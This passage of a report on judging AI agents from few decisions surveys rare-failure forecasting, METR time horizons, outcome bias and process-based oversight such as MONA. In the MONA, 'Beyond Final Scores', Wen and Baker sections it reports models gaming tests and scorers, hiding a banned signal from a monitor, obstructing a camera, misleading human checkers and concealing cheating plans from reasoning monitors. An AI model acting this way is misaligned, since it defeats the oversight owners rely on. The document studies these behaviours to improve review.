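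An owner can check the conversion on past changes, but Persson and colleagues show in a simulation that it can do fairly well on those and still be wrong about a new one. They conclude that the assumptions are hardest to justify where simulated people would be most useful. They recommend a small pilot with real people, and a larger one when a wrong decision would do more harm or the change is less like earlier ones. A manufacturer that signs one packaging contract a year can't run such a pilot because it has no other contracts to test.

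Estimating long-run results from a simulation takes a second surrogate step, from the early result to the late one. In the earlier example, version B of the purchasing agent had ten more smooth first months per hundred contracts, each worth 0.3 of a good year, for a gain of three points. Suppose the ten came from simulated suppliers. If the real increase could be anywhere from half to twice the simulated one, and a smooth start could be worth 0.1 to 0.5 of a good year, B's gain is between half a point and ten points. Even this range assumes that B affects the year's result only through the first month.

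### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

The owner can identify some failures without knowing the outcome, because the choice itself is the failure. For example, an agent that accepts unlimited liability has made a mistake even if nobody sues. Replay can show how often the agent does this in a given situation, and a forecasting method uses those results to estimate how often it will do so in untested situations.

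Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model's answers vary. Ask it the same thing 10,000 times and it may misbehave twice. They call the share of bad answers the elicitation probability of that query. A test that asks each query once records almost nothing but passes, while elicitation probabilities reveal which queries came close to causing a failure. The method has four steps:

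1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Convert it into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries with a score above ψ.
4. Extend the line. The score that one query in n exceeds is −(ln n + b)/a.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect the one that produces a straight line.

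Take an agent that its developer has tested on 1,000 contract situations. One in a hundred has at least a 0.01% chance of making the agent accept unlimited liability, and one in a thousand has at least a 0.1% chance. These correspond to scores of −2.22 and −1.93, so the score rises by 0.29 each time the situations become ten times rarer. Extending the line gives:

| Situations this bad or worse | Chance of the mistake in each | How the developer knows |
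|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5% | Forecast |

If the agent handles a million contracts, the developer should expect the worst one to cause the mistake about one time in twenty, although no tested situation caused it much more often than one time in a thousand.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method mainly on Anthropic's models. In one set of experiments, they forecast how likely the most effective of many requests was to extract instructions for making a dangerous substance. When they used 900 requests to forecast the most effective of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The forecast was too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, about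 a third of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. The researchers also gave a model many different sets of standing instructions and forecast how often it would choose a power-seeking or self-protecting option in multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts were off by an average of five percentage points.

An error of a factor of ten is large for a decision about a contract. If the forecast is 2%, the true figure might be 0.2%, which an owner could perhaps accept, or 20%. But most owners would otherwise have no estimate.

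The owner with fifty contracts a year will struggle to supply enough test queries, since Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000. Measuring a probability of 0.01% by repetition takes well over 10,000 runs, so measuring it in 1,000 situations at €2 a run would cost more than €20 million. Jones and colleagues avoided this in most of their experiments by reading the probability of a specific answer directly from the model, which works better for a fixed sentence than for a negotiation. They also suggest dropping a query early when it clearly will not reach the top ten.

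The method depends on the tail staying straight over the whole range of the forecast, and on the test queries coming from the same mix as the real ones. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that forecasts can be too low when either condition fails. They used real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic to forecast the highest chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, in one example with 250 test prompts and 2,050 others by a factor of about 60.

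Rare kinds of input are one cause. A kind that makes up one prompt in 1,000 has a 78% chance of being absent from 250 test prompts and an 87% chance of turning up among 2,050 others. If it is absent from the tests, the line describes only the more common kinds. The manufacturer's tests could likewise miss the case with two bidders, one of them close to bankruptcy.

Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecaster can predict rare cases from common ones that carry no information about them, so they change the model instead. They train it until the forecast from a small sample matches its worst results on a large one. They tested this in two small experiments, a game in which the model must keep a password secret and a grid in which an agent must avoid traps. The training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 to 60 and made the worst failures less likely, about as much as training directly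 against them did. Only a developer can do this training, and it needs a large set of inputs from the start.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of samples needed for the first step to between a twentieth and a tenth of the usual number. They alter a model's internal activations so that it misbehaves more often, count the failures, and use importance sampling to correct for the change. They also sampled unaltered models repeatedly. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, and to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. Harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an owner can't use one saved situation as a guide to others that look like it. *Estimating Rare Events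 in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers another way to estimate single probabilities, which could be used in the forecast of Jones and colleagues.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that an owner could use without seeing inside the model. It takes a sample of prompts, selects the tenth that produce the worst behaviour, generates more prompts like those, and repeats. Three rounds reach behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 prompts, and the researchers needed as few as 200 queries. They tested the method on overlong and repetitive answers, which a program can measure without a judge. The prompts come from a random process, and the researchers warn that the resulting probabilities are for comparing models and don't estimate how often a failure will happen in real use.

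### Too few long tasks

All of these methods need a stock of test situations, and even organisations that specialise in testing have few for long tasks. METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a larger suite, with 228 tasks instead of 170. The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but only five take 16 hours or more.

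Five tasks give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If a model solves three of them, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. METR's May 2026 estimate of the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. This means the model could do half of the tasks that take a person one working day, or half of those that take well over a working week.

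With so few long tasks, the answer depends increasingly on the analyst's choices. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one modelling mistake lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

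The human times are also uncertain. METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as exact, and uses an estimate for tasks that nobody completed. In the blog post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounts for this uncertainty and finds that the margins of error grow by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. The speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is much better established than any single model's figure.

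Long tasks are scarce largely because they are expensive to make. To show that a model is 99% reliable on week-long tasks, the model would have to complete about 300 of them without a failure. Paying one person to spend 40 hours making each task, at $100 an hour, would cost $1.2 million before any testing began. Nobody could build a set of year-long supply contracts this way.

METR has since added tasks to its suite. Some take people far longer than the original tasks and others are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The full title of METR's 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. In one task,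 METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this weakness affects the whole approach. Tests that a machine can mark favour clear-cut tasks, so in his view they overstate what models can do with messy real work. He cites OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI. Between June and October, the length of task that models manage 80% of the time grew far more slowly in these data than extrapolating the charts would suggest. The data are also biased, since they cover only the work that staff chose to hand over. But his criticism applies with some force to a purchasing agent, whose work no machine can mark.

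## Judging the decision instead of its outcome

A purchasing director can judge an agent's choice of supplier by reading the file the day after the agent signs the contract. The file shows which bids the agent compared, whether it called the references, and why it preferred one bidder. The director doesn't need to wait a year for the outcome or have a second contract for comparison. Firms, hospitals and courts have long judged rare decisions this way.

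### Learning from a few cases

*Experiencing the Improbable*, a paper on organisational learning, distinguishes two views of rare events. One treats them as probabilities to estimate from how often they happen, as in an A/B test, and the other treats them as occasions to work out what happened and why.

*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations learn from rare events. Some learn more from each event by recording many aspects of it and asking people with different interests to interpret it. A supply contract, for example, has one final result, but an organisation can also record the dozens of smaller things that went well or badly along the way. Others imagine events that nearly happened, much as an owner replays an agent's decision.

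The Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1 rev2* (2022) points out that the fewer accidents airlines have, the less they can learn from them. It recommends studying a single event as a detailed story instead of counting it as one data point, and learning from processes as well as outcomes. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes how the aviation and nuclear industries investigate their few accidents in great detail and also look for warning signs in near accidents.

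Near accidents are ambiguous, though. When two aircraft pass too close, an airline can conclude that its procedures are dangerous or that its safeguards work. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses, in which chance helped to avert failure, than from obvious failures. A purchasing agent that skips the credit check and happens to pick a sound supplier leaves a similarly ambiguous record, and most owners would count it as a success.

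People who study one event closely can also agree on the wrong explanation. March and colleagues treat agreement and correctness as separate goals, and warn that the methods they describe guarantee neither.

### Outcome bias

A reviewer who already knows how a decision turned out tends to judge it by the result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven matched pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.7 points. Of the eight students asked whether the outcome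 should count, seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

Students might have suspected that the doctor knew something they didn't, so another experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, his choice scored 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. In a third experiment, 111 students read about a classmate who had picked decks of cards for both of them, and said how willing they were to let the classmate pick again. Of the 56 who read that the classmate had won, 18 became more willing and one less. Of the 55 who read that the classmate had lost, five became more willing and 20 less.

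Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The gap in ratings of the decision between success and failure was 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, larger than in the original study. It was still 0.6 among people who said outcomes should not count.

Baron and Hershey accept that a result can be evidence about a decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a reason to hide it. The results of a series of similar decisions can also reveal the odds, as drawing cards from an unknown deck gradually shows how many are red. Neither reason applies to a single decision whose full record the judge has read.

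An owner who stores everything an agent read can see what the agent knew when it decided, more fully than a board usually can with a manager. The owner can also more easily keep the outcome from biasing the review, by giving the old file to a model that has never seen the result. A director who knows that the supplier went bankrupt can't forget it. Human reviewers have to make an effort to set the outcome aside, and Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019) advises its staff to consider what was known at the time of a decision before giving feedback on it.

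### How much the file adds to the result

Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how to pay people whose effort nobody can see, gives a reason to look at the file as well as the result. In *Moral Hazard and Observability*, Holmström (1979) considers an employer who observes an outcome x and perhaps another signal y. The best pay s satisfies

1/u′(s(x, y)) = λ + μ × f_a(x, y | a) / f(x, y | a).

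Here u is the worker's utility of money, f is the probability of seeing x and y when the worker's effort is a, and f_a is how fast that probability rises with effort. λ and μ are constants. Pay should therefore be higher after evidence that hard work makes more likely. The signal y drops out of the formula only if x already contains all the information about effort that y provides. The employer should use any signal that adds information about effort, even a noisy one, and ignore anything that reflects only luck.

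The same logic applies to an owner who is deciding whether to keep an agent. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful agent picks a good supplier 80% of the time and a careless one 60%. One contract that goes well raises the probability that the agent is careful from 50% to 57%. Suppose also that a careful agent calls the references 95% of the time and a careless one 30%. If the owner sees in the log that the agent called them, the probability rises to 76%, about the same as after four good contracts in a row. Together, the call and one good contract raise it to 81%.

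This advantage can disappear if the owner starts rewarding the agent for making the calls. A careless agent could then call every reference and ignore the answers, and the owner would learn nothing from the log. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) showed that paying for the part of a job that is easy to measure can draw effort away from the rest.

### Boards, audits and approval rules

American company law judges directors largely by how they make decisions. Courts usually don't hold directors liable if they decided in good faith and with adequate information, even when the decision loses money. In 1980 the directors of Trans Union agreed to sell the company for $55 a share when the shares traded at about $38. They had met for two hours and heard a 20-minute presentation. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that they had failed to inform themselves properly, despite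 the high price.

Companies have several ways to check a decision without waiting for its result:

| Check | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Board discussion | Options that nobody considered, conflicts of interest, risks outside the proposal | Errors in the facts that management supplied |
| Audit of the file | Missing bids, skipped checks, payments over the limit | A complete file with a poor conclusion |
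| Approval before signing | Unusual amounts, unknown suppliers, clauses on the approver's list | Anything the request leaves out, and faults in the hundredth request of the day |

All three work best against carelessness and fraud. They are weaker against honest misjudgements, because the reviewer would often have made the same ones. They also rely on records that the person under review helped to write. Agents are easier to review in this respect because software can log every call and document automatically, so a reviewer can check the log to see whether an agent called a reference.

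### Training on steps instead of answers

AI developers face the same choice between process and outcome when they train models. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared the two on school mathematics problems. Rewarding only the final answer produced about as many correct answers as having people mark each step. But models more often reached correct answers through faulty reasoning unless their training used judgements of the steps, or a model that imitated such judgements.

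In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) trained one model to grade each step of a solution and another to grade whole solutions by their final answers. They then used each model to pick the best of many attempts at harder problems. The step-grading model picked a correct solution 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the other model.

A mathematician can check each step of a proof separately, but an agent's steps change the situation for the steps that follow. Even if a developer rewards every step, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose early steps that make later rewards easier to get. The agent can therefore learn to cheat through a series of steps that each look fine.

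### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tried to remove the incentive for such plans. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, is short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It trains each action on the reward for that action alone, and ignores all later rewards. In situation s, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's approval, meaning an estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer gives this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. A purchasing agent would earn approval for requesting a third bid if the director thought a third bid worth having, however the year went. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

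Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, giving both the same rewards.

In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. Another model rewarded each correct test, and the program's reward depended on how many of the tests it passed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. It earned more reward than the model trained with MONA but did worse on a separate set of good tests.

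In another experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model never triggered the monitor but still used nationality, by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

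The last was a simple grid game in which an agent is supposed to push one block into a hole while a camera watches. Agents that looked several steps ahead learned to obstruct the camera and push in two blocks for double the reward, but the MONA agent did not.

Farquhar and colleagues found the cheating in the loan summaries by changing only the nationality and running the model again. No one would have found it by reading the summaries one at a time. An owner could test an agent's decision in a similar way, without any outcome data. For example, they could swap the bidders' names in a saved file, replay the decision, and check whether the agent's choice changes.

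### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA can't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played in a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. An overseer would probably have disapproved of the move, which experts first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues thought the AI systems of early 2025 were too weak to need MONA, and recommended better monitoring for them.

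If the overseer sees a decision's consequences before approving it, the model can learn to manipulate the approval. In one experiment, a fixed copy of the model finished each loan case, and the result served as the approval. The cheating returned because the model learned to write summaries that steered the fixed copy. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want approval to depend on whether a plan seems good in advance, which is also what Baron and Hershey ask of a fair judge.

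MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that just returned the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. A negotiation divides easily into emails and offers, so MONA could remove the incentive to plant a clause in March for an advantage in June. But signing a year-long contract is a single step, which the overseer has to judge as a whole.

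### Research agents with equal scores and different faults

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, scored the process of agents on long research tasks. They gave seven models 36 programming and machine-learning tasks, each with a limit of two to twelve hours, and ran every model three times on each task. The model usage alone cost about $100,000. A program scored each version of the agent's work during the run, and the researchers computed three process scores from these records:

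- Solution framing measures how quickly the agent finds a strong approach.
- Execution measures how reliably its changes run and give correct results.
- Feedback control measures whether it keeps its best version and recovers after a change makes things worse.

| | Final result | Solution framing | Execution | Feedback control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.555 | 0.958 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.555 | 0.889 | 0.920 |

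An owner who saw only the final results would treat these two models as equals, but their process scores suggest different fixes, such as stricter checks before Gemini submits its code and a rule that makes GPT-5.5 return to its best version.

Process scores can mislead too. Li and colleagues warn that a short run can earn a high score for feedback control without showing any recovery. Gemini submitted an average of only 2.5 versions per run, against ten for GPT-5.5, so it had few setbacks, and it recovered less well from those it had.

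They also tried to improve an agent by studying a few of its runs. Claude Opus 4.8 examined how a weaker model, LongCat-2.0, behaved on three tasks, then revised its surrounding software and standing instructions over four rounds. Most of the changes were ordinary good practice, such as saving each improvement and restoring the best version before finishing. LongCat's average score rose by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same kind, but did not clearly improve on unrelated kinds.

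Reading the work also exposed cheating that the final scores rewarded. Of the 252 best solutions, 16 exploited quirks in the scoring. In a separate experiment, Gemini was supposed to speed up a calculation but instead stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed test. This raised its score by 0.62 without making the calculation any faster.

The process scores needed an automatic check at every stage. A purchasing agent has no such check, so a person or another model has to do the scoring.

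### How far to trust a model as judge

Model judges agree with experts fairly well when somebody has broken the work into small, checkable requirements. In OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), agents tried to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, and the papers' authors helped to divide the work into 8,316 requirements. The best model judge scored 0.83 against human graders, where 1 is complete agreement.

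A judge could also check the choice of a supplier against a list of requirements, such as three bids, a credit check and no unlimited liability. But checking each part separately can miss faults in the whole. In MONA's programming task, the judge had to mark whether each test was correct, and the model satisfied it with ten correct tests that were useless together.

Li and colleagues did not use model judges for their process scores, but they did use one to sort the 252 solutions by type. People then reviewed every solution the judge had labeled novel and kept the label for only three. Because they checked only these candidates, they would have missed any novel solution that the judge had put in another group.

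People aren't a perfect standard either. Experts often disagreed about which step had caused a long run to fail, so a model judge can't agree with all of them. The testers who felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update couldn't say what was wrong with it.

### What a reviewer is worth to an owner with fifty decisions

Suppose a reviewer checks each of the agent's fifty decisions a year before it takes effect. At the usual 70% success rate, 15 are bad. The reviewer catches 60% of the bad decisions and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones, for a total of 12.5 rejections a year, 3.5 of them mistaken. If the agent or a person then decides the rejected cases again with a 70% chance of success, 8.75 turn out well, compared with 3.5 without the review. The owner gains about five good decisions a year. The best A/B test for this owner gained 0.3 when versions differed by a typical amount.

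Even a poor reviewer, who catches a third of the bad decisions and rejects one in seven good ones, would add two good decisions a year. Second attempts will often be good less than 70% of the time, because the reviewer tends to reject hard cases, but the gain could be much smaller and still exceed the gain from the test.

The reviewer's verdicts are much less useful for comparing two versions of the agent. The better reviewer approves 90% of good decisions and 40% of bad ones, so a five-point increase in the agent's share of good decisions raises the approval rate by only 2.5 points. Detecting that increase takes 4,800 decisions per arm by the sample size rule, compared with 1,344 if the owner knew the true results. So an owner with few decisions should use reviews mainly to correct individual decisions and find out why they went wrong.

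### Checking the reviewer

The owner also needs to know how good the reviewer is. If rejected decisions never go ahead, nobody finds out whether they would have succeeded. To find out, the owner could carry out every decision for a while, including the rejected ones. With the better reviewer, 84% of approved decisions and 28% of rejected ones turn out well, and a year's fifty decisions will usually be enough to detect that difference. With the poor reviewer, the rates are 75% and 50%, and detecting the difference takes about 190 decisions, nearly four years' worth. In both cases the owner has to accept contracts that the reviewer advised against, and then wait a year for the last results.

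A cheaper test would be to have the reviewer rate old files with the results removed, such as the 100 contracts that the manufacturer's managers signed in earlier years. But the managers turned down the worst bids before signing, so this test would show little about whether the reviewer catches obvious mistakes. The reviewer might also rate an agent's files less accurately than people's.

An agent's explanations can be persuasive and wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval and then had people check the answers under time pressure. The training made the models no better at the tasks, but it raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming problems. An agent trained on its reviewers' approval could likewise learn to make bad decisions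 look good.

Reading the agent's private reasoning helps only if the developer doesn't train on it too heavily. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI penalised a model whenever a monitor found plans to cheat in its written reasoning. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its plans.

An owner can reduce this risk by having the reviewer read the bids and the log before the agent's explanation, or without it. Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent is more likely to cheat within a single step if it can argue for its action before the overseer decides. But reviewing without the explanation takes longer, and the reviewer will sometimes reject an unusual choice that the agent had a good reason for.
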